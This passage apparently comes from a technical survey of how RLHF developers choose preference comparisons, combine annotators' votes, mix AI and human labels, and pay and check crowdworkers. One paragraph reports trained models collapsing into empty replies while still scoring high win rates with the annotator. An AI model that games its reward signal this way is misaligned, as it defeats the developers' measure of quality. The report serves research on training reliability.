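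After 256 labels, the film-review model trained on chosen pairs gave better answers than its starting version 82% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on random pairs. After 768 labels, the gap had narrowed, with win rates of 90% and 88%. On the summary task, where the models' summaries were compared with human-written ones, the win rates after 512 labels were 60% with chosen pairs and 56% with random pairs. Choosing pairs brought no advantage on either task over the first 128 labels. Before training, p equals p₀, so every implied reward is zero and the rule can't distinguish between pairs.

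### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Three studies from 2026 tested active learning on more recent language models. Melikidze and colleagues compared the most rules for choosing comparisons. They kept the prompts, candidate answers and simulated annotator the same, and used each rule to pick one pair of answers for each of about 60,000 prompts. The annotator, a language model with 235 billion parameters, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and preferred the answer with the higher average rating.

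For each rule, they trained two models from the same open model with eight billion parameters. One was a language model trained with DPO, which they tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended requests. The other was a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

An example shows how differently the rules behave. Suppose a prompt has four candidate answers, and the current reward model estimates a score for each, with a margin of error: A is 2.0 ± 0.5, B is 1.8 ± 0.3, C is −1.0 ± 0.4 and D is −0.5 ± 1.5.

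DeltaUCB picks A and D because the largest possible difference is between A at 2.5 and D at −2.0, even though C's estimate is lower than D's. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) makes two random draws. It picks the answer with the highest value in the first draw, which is A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and the answer with the lowest value in the second, which is C two thirds of the time and D otherwise. DRTS therefore always pairs a good answer with a poor one, but the pair varies.

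The three older rules in the study come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of learning which of several options is best by comparing two at a time. Double Thompson sampling tries to draw the best answer both times, so it picks A and B. MaxMinLCB also picks A and B, because it takes the answer with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the answer against which that chance is lowest. InfoMax chooses the pair with the widest range of plausible winning probabilities, so it picks C and D, where C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 8% to 80%.

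The table shows the results of these tendencies on the real prompts. The score gap is the average difference between the annotator's ratings of the two answers. Benchmark scores run from 0 to 1. The starting model scored 0.506 on the language benchmarks and 0.290 on the reward benchmark.

| Selection rule | Pair in the example | Score gap | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
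| Random | Any | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | C and D | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | Most often A and C | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | A and D | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

With DPO, the two rules that select pairs with large gaps produced more than twice the gain of random selection. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat training on 60,000 random ones. All three dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection. Two of them succeeded at their original task of finding the best answers, with preferred answers averaging about 4.9 out of 5. But their rejected answers averaged 4.6 or more, which left DPO little contrast to learn from.

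The ranking changes for reward models. InfoMax, which tied for last under DPO, does slightly better than random selection, which itself does well. A reward model has to score answers of every quality, and random pairs cover the whole range. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more for reward models than a large gap in quality. InfoMax mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict. The two rules that compared only strong answers probably scored low because they gave the reward model few examples of bad ones.

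### How far the large-gap result carries

The table somewhat overstates the gains from the two new rules. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection five times with different random seeds, the average gain after DPO was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice that of random pairs. For reward models, however, the averages fell to 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. One likely reason is that the team tried 12 combinations of settings for these rules and kept the ones that scored best on the same benchmarks, while random selection had no such settings to tune.

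The number of labels also excludes the data used in earlier training. The reward model that guided selection was a set of small heads on top of an existing reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which had already been trained on a large collection of preference data. A developer in a specialised field with no such model might get much less accurate predictions in the early rounds, and so save fewer labels.

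The advantage of chosen comparisons shrinks under other training methods. Melikidze and colleagues tried IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that learn from the same kind of labels. With IPO, DRTS gained 0.158, DeltaUCB 0.126 and random selection 0.123. With SimPO, the gains were 0.181, 0.175 and 0.166. Repeated SimPO runs on a fixed dataset had a standard deviation of 0.015, as large as the gap between DRTS and random selection. Random pairs with SimPO beat the best selection rule with DPO, but this order reverses when AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark of open-ended requests, is left out.

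One of the comparison methods needed no annotator. It always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. With DPO it gained 0.137, more than either new rule, but it produced a poor reward model (+0.100) and did worse than random pairs under IPO and SimPO. Its success with DPO suggests that much of the benefit under DPO comes from a reliable contrast between strong and weak writing, and may be weak evidence of how well the model has learned anyone's preferences.

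### Updating the model while labels arrive

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in labels of the three studies. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, their algorithm performed as well as standard RLHF did with 200,000. They measured performance as the chance that the simulated annotator would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 prompts not used in training.

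That comparison changes two things at once. In the standard version, called offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the answers and the annotator labels them before the language model trains. In the online version, both the reward model and the language model train after every 64 labels, so the annotator compares answers from the current model. The model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the algorithm picks two at random for the annotator to compare. The full algorithm replaces random selection with the variance rule.

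Only the last step tests active learning. Asghari and colleagues plot each version's win rate separately and describe both the gain from online updating and the gain from selection as enormous. They do not state how many labels selection saves over random pairs once updating is online. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both changes together, and some of it would remain if a developer kept choosing pairs at random.

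With earlier online updating methods, performance improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this. The team also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model, but could not get competitive results.

One of their examples shows what kind of pair the selection rule picks. The prompt asks whether a remark about the water in vegetables expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. Among sixteen answers, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the annotator has to choose between two different judgments of the sentiment.

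The abstract also mentions a thousandfold saving, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of the full algorithm and of offline RLHF. Here w(n) is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants that differ between the two. Extending both curves, they predict that their algorithm would achieve with a million labels what offline RLHF would achieve with a billion.

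The prediction is very sensitive to b, which sets how fast the win rate climbs. To match the win rate the full algorithm reaches with n labels, offline RLHF needs a number of labels that grows as n raised to the power b₁/b₂, where b₁ is the full algorithm's value of b and b₂ is offline RLHF's. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, that ratio must be about 2.2. A ratio of 1.8 would make the saving at a million labels about 230-fold. A thousandfold saving at a million labels implies a billion offline labels, 5,000 times the experiment's 200,000 training prompts. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep climbing towards 100%, and the answer would be very different if either levelled off earlier.

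### Where random selection held its own

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let random selection benefit from online updating too. The study trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the current model writes the candidate answers and learns from the labels without a separate reward model. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The simulated annotator was one of three reward models or one of three versions of GPT-5.

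The active rule closely follows the one from Muldrew and colleagues. It first keeps the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Oh and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and annotator three times and measured how often the annotator preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

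Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels. When GPT-5 labeled the pairs and the largest of the four models was trained on them, random pairs led to a win rate of 54.7% and chosen pairs to 49.0%, where 50% means no change.

The active rule was also about 20 times slower than random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9. At the 30 cents per label that Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers, a batch of 64 labels would cost about $19, and three extra minutes on one processor would be a minor expense. The delay is hard to justify when a language model supplies labels almost for free. For a developer who pays people, the lack of a performance gain is a more serious objection than the delay.

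Oh and colleagues did find one possible use for active selection. Some models collapsed during training, learning to produce replies the annotator preferred while losing the ability to answer. In one run, a model's replies grew shorter until all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. To detect such collapses, the team also tracked accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks. On the harmlessness task, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in three of the 12 combinations with random selection, and in none with the active rule. For one small model, the average fall was 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which would be consistent with one of its three runs losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing.

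Active selection did not give the same protection on general instructions, where accuracy fell by more than nine points in three of the nine combinations for each method. With only three runs apiece, one more or one fewer collapse would change the comparison, so the evidence that active selection prevents collapse is weak.

### Why the studies disagree

The three results are compatible because the studies had very different material to select comparisons from. This explanation is partly inference, since no study varied all the conditions below.

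| | Source of the answers | Main comparison | What the rule seeks | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | Random pairs from the same answers | Large predicted gap, allowing for uncertainty | Yes, to choose pairs |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 answers from the model in training | Offline RLHF with random pairs | High variance in the predicted choice | Yes, to choose pairs and train the model |
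| Oh and colleagues | Several answers from the model in training | Online DPO with random pairs | Uncertain prompts, then a large implied gap | No |

The variety of the candidate answers has the most direct evidence. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their DPO experiment with fewer answering models, using DRTS to choose the pairs. DRTS looks for large gaps in quality, so it needs candidate answers that differ in quality. Using all 30 models gave a gain of 0.112. Using only the 15 largest gave 0.017, less than random pairs from the full set, while the five largest and five smallest together gave 0.090.

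Oh and colleagues drew all their answers from one model at a time. Two answers from the same capable model are likely to be similar in quality, so the pairs may have differed too little for their selection rule to help. They offer a related explanation, that answers from the current model are already relevant to its training, which makes even random pairs useful. Muldrew and colleagues also used a single model's answers and did see a gain, so variety across models can't be strictly necessary. However, their models were small and old, and a film review can easily turn out positive or negative, so their answers may have varied enough for selection to help.

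The baselines differ just as much. The tenfold saving in the DeepMind study is relative to an offline method, while Oh and colleagues compared their rule with random selection that also used online updating. If online updating accounts for much of the tenfold saving, the two studies' results are closer than they appear.

The third difference is whether the rules account for uncertainty in the model's estimates. Both studies with a gain used many small heads to estimate this uncertainty. The rule in Oh and colleagues' study had only one implied reward per answer and could not tell a well-supported difference from a guess. A large implied difference often marks a confident mistake when the model is weak, but with a strong model it may mostly mark pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and the DPO formula gives those labels very little weight. This would explain why a rule that helped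 in 2024 no longer did in 2026, but it is a conjecture.

Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, on models of up to seven billion parameters. Their result is good evidence against using the rule by default in online DPO. A rule with a better estimate of uncertainty, or one with more varied answers to choose from, might do better in the same setting.

### Close calls and large gaps

Active learning theory gives reasons to ask annotators about close calls, but the best results with DPO came from clear-cut pairs. Under DPO, the language model trains on the same pairs that the annotator labels, so the choice of pairs has to suit both labeling and training.

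A separate reward model removes this constraint. In the DeepMind study, the algorithm asked the annotator about the pair with the most uncertain outcome. It then trained the language model on that pair and on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the sixteen, which the annotator had never compared. For another 64 prompts, it trained on four pairs per prompt without asking for any labels. Much of the training therefore used pairs with large gaps in predicted reward, which the reward model could find without the annotator.

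In Melikidze and colleagues' study, closeness alone did not help even for training a reward model. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB chose the closest pairs, and the resulting reward models were worse than the one trained on random pairs. InfoMax also chose fairly close pairs and did better, but it chose them for their high model uncertainty.

Large gaps could have a further advantage with human annotators that this experiment cannot show. The simulated annotator gave each answer a fixed score, so it would always choose the same winner, however small the difference, whereas people are less consistent when two answers are close. Double Thompson sampling with human annotators would therefore probably produce many labels that were close to random, which would strengthen the case for large gaps under DPO. However, people also misjudge large gaps when the flaw in the worse answer is hard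 to see.

### Tests with human labels

None of the three 2026 studies collected new answers from people during the experiment. Asghari and colleagues came closest to human choices, because their simulated annotator was trained on real labels and sampled each answer from the Bradley-Terry model. It therefore made more errors when the two options were nearly equal, but it lacked the shared biases and fatigue of real annotators.

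Some earlier experiments used human labels, but few of them allow a fair comparison with random selection. Neither the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues nor the participants in the robot study by Bıyık and colleagues were compared with people answering random questions. The experiment by Gleave and Irving is the most informative of this group because it compared several rules with random selection on thousands of real human judgements. It found no benefit, but it used a small language model and an ensemble that estimated uncertainty poorly. The result is therefore stronger evidence about that ensemble than about what a better estimate could achieve.

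In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested rules for selecting comparisons on recorded movements of simulated robots and vehicles. They first checked whether the reward affected performance on each task. On many standard tasks, training with a reward of zero everywhere worked about as well as training with the true reward, so success on those tasks would not have shown that the labels helped. Five tasks passed this check.

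With simulated labels, choosing the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most beat random selection on four of these five tasks and lost on the other, a traffic simulation. In a small maze, it reached 93.5% of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 78.2% for random pairs. The team also tried estimating uncertainty with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and records how the prediction changes. With dropout, choosing pairs by disagreement lost to random selection on four of the five tasks, which suggests that a poor estimate of uncertainty can be worse than none.

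Shin and colleagues then ran a pilot study in which six people each answered 100 random comparisons to teach a simulated robot to reach a goal in a maze. The algorithm then chose which of those answers to learn from. Ensemble disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. Pooling all six participants' answers gave better results than most participants' answers did alone, probably because the algorithm had more comparisons to choose from. The pilot shows that the method can work with real human answers, but with six people and one scored task, it was too small to establish how large the advantage over random selection is.

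In this pilot and in Gleave and Irving's experiment, people had answered all the questions before the algorithm chose any. Their answers contain real human errors, but not the errors people might make when answering one difficult comparison after another. Such tests also don't measure whether chosen comparisons take longer to answer. In Muldrew and colleagues' film-review task, 512 chosen labels did about as well as 768 random ones, with win rates of 87% and 88%. If human annotators needed 50% more time for each chosen comparison, a developer who pays by the hour would save no money.

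## Choosing annotators and combining their answers

Developers have to decide which comparisons to ask about, who answers each one, and how many people to ask. Asking several people the same question can correct individual mistakes, but it uses up labels that could have gone to other comparisons.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine several answers is to take the most common one. Suppose three annotators work independently and each picks the better answer 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five annotators would raise this to 83.7%.

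The formula 1 − H(q) gives 0.12 bits for one answer at 70% accuracy and 0.25 bits for the majority of three such answers. If the same three people each answer a different comparison, they provide 0.36 bits in total, 44% more for the same number of labels. So new questions are the better default when comparisons are plentiful and cheap.

Part of the loss is avoidable, because a majority label doesn't record how many annotators agreed. Under the same assumptions, the three annotators are unanimous 37% of the time, and are then right in 93% of cases. When they split two to one, two opposing votes cancel out, so the majority is right in only 70% of cases, the same as a single annotator. Keeping the vote counts raises the information from three answers to 0.31 bits. A simple way to do this is to train the reward model on all three votes as separate labels.

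### When repeating a question pays

Collecting several labels on the same comparison becomes worthwhile when the comparison is expensive to produce. Suppose preparing a comparison costs c times as much as one label. Three labels on one comparison then cost as much as c + 3 labels, and one label on each of three comparisons costs as much as 3c + 3. If the developer keeps only the majority label, repetition gives more information for the money once c exceeds 0.85. If the developer keeps the vote counts, the threshold falls to 0.27. At the 30 cents per label that Dubois and colleagues paid, those thresholds are about 25 cents and 8 cents per comparison. Two short chat replies cost much less than that to generate, but two long research reports may cost more. Reading time does not count towards c, since every annotator has to read both answers anyway.

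Developers also often collect repeated labels for test sets. Suppose one reward model picks the better answer 90% of the time and another 80%. Against test labels that are right 70% of the time, they would score 66% and 62%, if all errors are independent. Majority labels from three annotators would widen the gap from 4 points to 5.7. Tripling the number of test questions would rank the two models slightly more reliably than labeling each question three times, so repeated labels are useful mainly when the scores themselves have to be meaningful or when developers want to study individual mistakes. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images, three annotators judged each example in the general categories. The project offered its experts $250 an hour.

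Some developers keep only the unanimous answers. *RMB* (2024), another reward-model benchmark, did this to build a small reference set for checking AI judges. Its three annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. If those figures are averages over pairs of annotators, all three would have agreed on only about 55% and 79%. Keeping only unanimous answers makes the reference set more accurate, but it leaves out the contested comparisons, on which an AI judge is most likely to differ from people.

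Asking several annotators the same questions also helps to identify careless ones. Two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of comparisons, while someone clicking at random agrees with either of them on 50%. After 50 shared questions, the random clicker's measured agreement has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 18-point gap starts to become detectable. Without shared questions, a developer would need gold questions, whose answers are already known.

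Finally, asking several people the same question is the only way to show that they want different things, and three answers are often too few. If the population is split 60 to 40, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 28% of the time, while ten will all agree less than 1% of the time.

### Estimating who is right

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the other two. When the accuracies are known, errors are independent and either answer is equally likely to be better, the best rule gives each vote the weight

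log(q / (1 − q))

This weight is 2.2 for the first annotator and 0.4 for each of the other two. The first annotator's answer therefore wins even when the other two both disagree with it, and it is right in 80% of those cases.

Developers rarely know these accuracies. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates them without any answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration, used it to combine annotators' votes. The method has four steps:

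1. Use the annotators' labels to estimate the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these estimates to find that annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the right answers again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle or a set number of rounds has passed.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each answer the same 100 comparisons. They all agree on 45. Ana is outvoted on 13, and Ben and Carl on 21 each. Measured against the majority, Ana's accuracy is 87%, and Ben's and Carl's are each 79%. With these accuracies, step 3 gives Ana's answer a 32% chance of being right on each of the 13 comparisons where she was outvoted.

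But Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 58 comparisons, while each agrees with Ana on 66. If the three make errors independently, the best explanation is that Ana is the most accurate. Each round therefore moves the disputed answers further towards hers, and from the seventh round onwards her answer is the more likely one. The accuracy estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ana and 70% for the others. If those are the true accuracies, the final labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for majority vote.

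The full method estimates separate error rates for each possible right answer. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) distinguishes this version from the symmetric one in this example. The difference matters for annotators who lean towards whichever answer they see first. Suppose such a person is right 90% of the time when the first answer is better, but only 60% of the time when the second is. They are then six times as likely to vote for the second answer when it is better as when it is worse, but only 2.25 times as likely to vote for the first answer when it is better as when it is worse. The full method can therefore use a biased annotator's votes.

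Theory also supports this kind of weighting. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the weighting rule that uses annotators' true error rates comes close to minimising an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, and the alternating procedure approximates that rule.

These results depend on annotators making mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl both prefer longer answers regardless of quality, they will agree more often, and the Dawid-Skene method will overestimate their accuracy. Majority vote would also be wrong in such cases, but the Dawid-Skene method would then give their votes more weight on other questions.

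### Choosing the annotator along with the question

Developers can also use estimates of reliability to decide which annotators to ask. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes many algorithms that first pick the most useful question and then the annotator with the best estimated performance on it. Early in a project, those estimates rest on few answers, some of them wrong, so an algorithm can settle on less reliable annotators. Some algorithms therefore start by trying out different annotators.

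In research on preferences this problem is called teacher selection. The usual approach adds a reliability parameter λ for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ · [R(A) − R(B)])

An annotator with λ = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large λ almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) used this model to study only the choice of annotator, with comparisons drawn at random. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added the cost of asking each annotator and let the algorithm decide when to ask.

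Surprisingly, the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. In D-optimal design, a comparison now contributes

λ² · p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

to the information matrix. If the two answers differ in reward by 1, the factor λ² · p(1 − p) is 0.42 for an annotator with λ = 2, but only 0.17 at λ = 5 and 0.005 at λ = 10. Someone who never errs reveals which answer is better but not by how much, while a less reliable annotator makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the error rate reveals its size. The factor is largest for an annotator who picks the better answer about 92% of the time.

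Freedman and colleagues give an example where the size of the differences in relevance matters. A system recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which types of paper are more relevant. Applied papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applied and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% applied and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If applied papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the order of the three types would be the same, but the second conference would have the higher average.

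The benefit of noise has limits. One professor in the example has a λ of 0.01 and would prefer an applied paper to a theory paper only 51.7% of the time. A developer would need about 800 of the professor's answers for the standard error to fall to 1.7 percentage points, the size of the deviation from 50%. A developer who only needs to know which answer is better gains nothing from an annotator's mistakes.

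Freedman and colleagues tested their algorithm on 20 simulated versions of this task. The algorithm earned more reward and estimated relevance more accurately when it could choose the professor. When the professor was drawn at random, it typically failed to find the best conference. The professors' accuracy ranged from guessing to near-perfect, which made the choice of annotator unusually important in this simulation.

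*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the annotator together. Each annotator has a separate reliability for each topic, since a person may judge legal answers well and mathematical ones badly. At each step, the algorithm picks the comparison and annotator that together most increase the determinant of the information matrix.

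In a simulation with 20 annotators, five topics and 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward weights was 3.30 when the annotator and the comparison were both chosen at random. Actively choosing only the annotator reduced the error to 2.16, only the comparison to 1.48, and both to 1.25, so the choice of comparison mattered more in this setting. However, setting every weight to zero would have given an error of about 1.12, so the results rank the methods but don't show that any of them learned the weights accurately.

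A second experiment used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with annotators divided into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics. A reward model was trained on 5,000 labels for each method, then used to pick the best of two to four answers per prompt. The picked answers had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100 when the algorithm chose both the comparison and the annotator, 68.4 when it chose only the comparison, and 68.7 with random choices. With larger batches, the advantage of choosing both over random choices fell to half a point.

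The PRISM experiment is also a limited test of choosing annotators. PRISM records only the ratings of the person who held each conversation, so another group's answer to the same comparison would have to come from a fitted model. Liu and colleagues estimated the annotators' reliability from preference data beforehand, and a new project would have to use some of its labels to do this. Further experiments used three language models as the annotators.

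All these methods assume that annotators share one set of rewards and differ only in how much random error they make. Liu and colleagues conclude from their theory that developers should not rely only on lawyers to judge legal answers. That may be reasonable if laypeople are just less consistent than lawyers. But if a confident false citation convinces most laypeople, they will repeatedly favour the wrong answer, which no positive value of λ can describe.

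### Dividing the labels between people and AI judges

An AI judge can serve as one more annotator that is very cheap but has its own biases. Several methods have it label most comparisons and ask people to label only those it is likely to get wrong.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label every comparison. They train a reward model on those labels, then compare the rewards it gives to the labelled winner and loser of each comparison. If the winner's reward is much higher, the label is probably right. If the loser's reward is higher, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data. The algorithm flips the most extreme of these conflicting labels and sends the next most extreme to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeats the process.

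On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's chat dataset, human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised accuracy on test comparisons from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's summarisation data, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team also trained language models with DPO on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model:

| Labels used for training | Win rate, chat | Win rate, summaries |
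|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The human corrections helped only when the team also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out doubtful AI labels. In a test on the chat data, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two measures, the same number of corrections brought accuracy to only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels at all. A few thousand corrections can easily have little effect when mixed with many more AI labels.

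If a 6% share of human labels were enough elsewhere, 100,000 AI labels and 6,000 human ones would cost about $2,400 at the prices Dubois and colleagues paid, compared with $30,000 for 100,000 human labels. But an accuracy near 90% is surprisingly high for HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The reference labels may have been cleaner than those a new project would get. The corrections also came from the same labels as the all-human baseline, so the experiment does not show how well people would label difficult comparisons one after another.

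The method can miss errors that the AI judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o always picks the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the wrong labels will look trustworthy. As a safeguard, the team asks people to check a sample of the most trusted labels, but this sample contains less than 0.1% of the data.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has the model in training label its own answers. The model answers each mathematics or physics problem eight times, and the algorithm pairs an answer that reaches the most common result with one that reaches the least common. If enough attempts agree, the algorithm can treat the answer with the most common result as the better one without further checking. An outside annotator checks the pairs with the least agreement. The annotator also checks some pairs with high agreement if the problem is unlike those the model is known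 to have solved correctly, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. The problems the model solved correctly serve as examples for generating new ones.

CoAct raised the share of problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved in a school mathematics test from 23.5% to 43.6%, after four rounds with 300 outside labels each. The model reached 34.6% with outside labels on random pairs and 39.4% with the best rival selection rule. Without self-labelled pairs and new problems, CoAct reached 36.4%. A stronger Qwen model rose from 88.4% to 94.8% with CoAct, only slightly above the 93.6% it reached with random pairs.

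The outside annotator was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, although the paper describes this as human-AI collaboration. The results show that a few reliable labels can complement many self-generated ones on problems with a definite solution. They do not show how human annotators would perform, or whether agreement among a model's own attempts indicates quality when people's tastes differ.

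CoAct also comes with a theorem about when AI labels help. Adding N AI labels with error rate e to M correct labels reduces the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one by a factor of at least

√(1 + N(1 − 2e)² / M)

With 1,000 correct labels and 4,000 AI labels that are wrong 25% of the time, the factor is √2, or about 1.4. In this formula, four such AI labels count as much as one correct label. But the theorem assumes that the AI's errors are random, so it does not cover a judge that favours long answers.

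In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues train a router to send each comparison to either people or a language model, and report better annotation quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models labelled comparisons under the same guidelines as the human annotators, with up to eight similar examples from a trusted reference set in the prompt. Each trusted label therefore influences many AI labels, so a mistake in one can spread to the others.

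### Disagreement as information

Weighting annotators by agreement can discount the votes of careful people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose 70% of annotators like brief answers and 30% like detailed ones. Half of the comparisons test facts, on which everyone is right 90% of the time. The other half differ only in length, so the two groups always disagree. With many annotators per comparison, the symmetric Dawid-Skene method will treat the larger group's preference as the correct answer and estimate the smaller group's accuracy at about 45%, the average of 90% on facts and 0% on length. An annotator with estimated accuracy q gets the weight log(q/(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below 50%. The smaller group's votes will therefore count slightly against the answers they choose, even on factual questions, where they are as reliable as everyone else.

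Teacher selection could make this worse. Its reliability parameter normally cannot fall below zero, so an algorithm would treat the smaller group as guessing and might stop asking them. The disagreement would then disappear from the data. Routing has a similar effect, because a comparison the AI judge labels confidently may never reach a person who would object.

Freedman and colleagues respond by limiting their method to annotators who share the same values. They leave the problem of combining different values to social choice theory, which studies how groups make collective decisions. Assuming shared values is reasonable for questions of fact. But low agreement alone doesn't show whether the assumption holds, so developers have to judge that before they use the method. They could also estimate annotators' reliability only from questions with a definite answer, so that the smaller group's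 votes on matters of taste keep their full weight.

Keeping the vote counts preserves evidence of disagreement, but it does not by itself protect the minority's preference. If seven of ten annotators prefer the brief answer, a reward model can learn to predict a 70% chance that an annotator will prefer it. A language model trained to maximise that reward will still tend to give everyone brief answers.

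The survey by Liu and colleagues describes reward models that take information about the annotator as an extra input. Such a model could learn that some people want detail and others do not, and the language model could answer each accordingly. Training the reward model requires enough labels from each group and a record of who gave them. It also cannot determine which answer to give when everyone has to receive the same one. The survey therefore treats the choice between modeling an average, a group's preferences, an individual's preferences or a compromise between groups as one to make before fitting a more elaborate model.

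## Paying and checking crowdworkers, and detecting undeclared AI use

Giving careless annotators' answers less weight limits the harm they do, but it doesn't make anyone read more carefully. Employers rely on recruitment, tests and pay to encourage careful reading. They also increasingly have to check that answers come from the person they hired, not a language model.

### What each check catches

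*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a fairly typical recruitment process on Prolific, an online platform for hiring research participants. The researchers admitted only people in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language, had attended college and had an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier work. They paid $12 an hour, and added to the payment if the work took longer than planned. Their test questions were four items on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed.

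| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment filter | People without the required language or education | False claims about oneself, and carelessness |
| Screening test before the work | People who misunderstand the guidelines | People who pass and then rush |
| Attention check, such as "select the first option" | People who don't read the question | People who read it and judge badly |
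| Gold question, which has a known answer and looks like the rest of the work | Wrong answers, whether from carelessness or lack of skill | People who recognise the gold questions |
| Repeated question | Random clicking | Consistent shortcuts, such as always picking the longer answer |

Employers may have to discard much of the work they pay crowdworkers for. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. They still paid all 41, which raised the cost per 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 answers and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

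### Gold questions as a contract

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat gold questions as part of a contract. The employer can't observe how carefully an annotator reads and has only the answers to n gold questions to go by. It therefore offers base pay plus a bonus for doing well enough on them. The annotator then chooses a level of effort, θ:

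annotator's gain = value of the pay − cost of effort θ

employer's gain = value of labels made with effort θ − pay

The annotator must gain at least as much from taking the job as from turning it down, and must gain the most by putting in the effort the employer wants.

Imagine an annotator who gets 95% of gold questions right by reading carefully and 50% by guessing. The work contains 100 gold questions that nobody can tell from the others. The chance of earning the bonus depends on the pass mark:

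| Share of questions read carefully | Chance of 85 or more right | Chance of 92 or more right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% | 5% |

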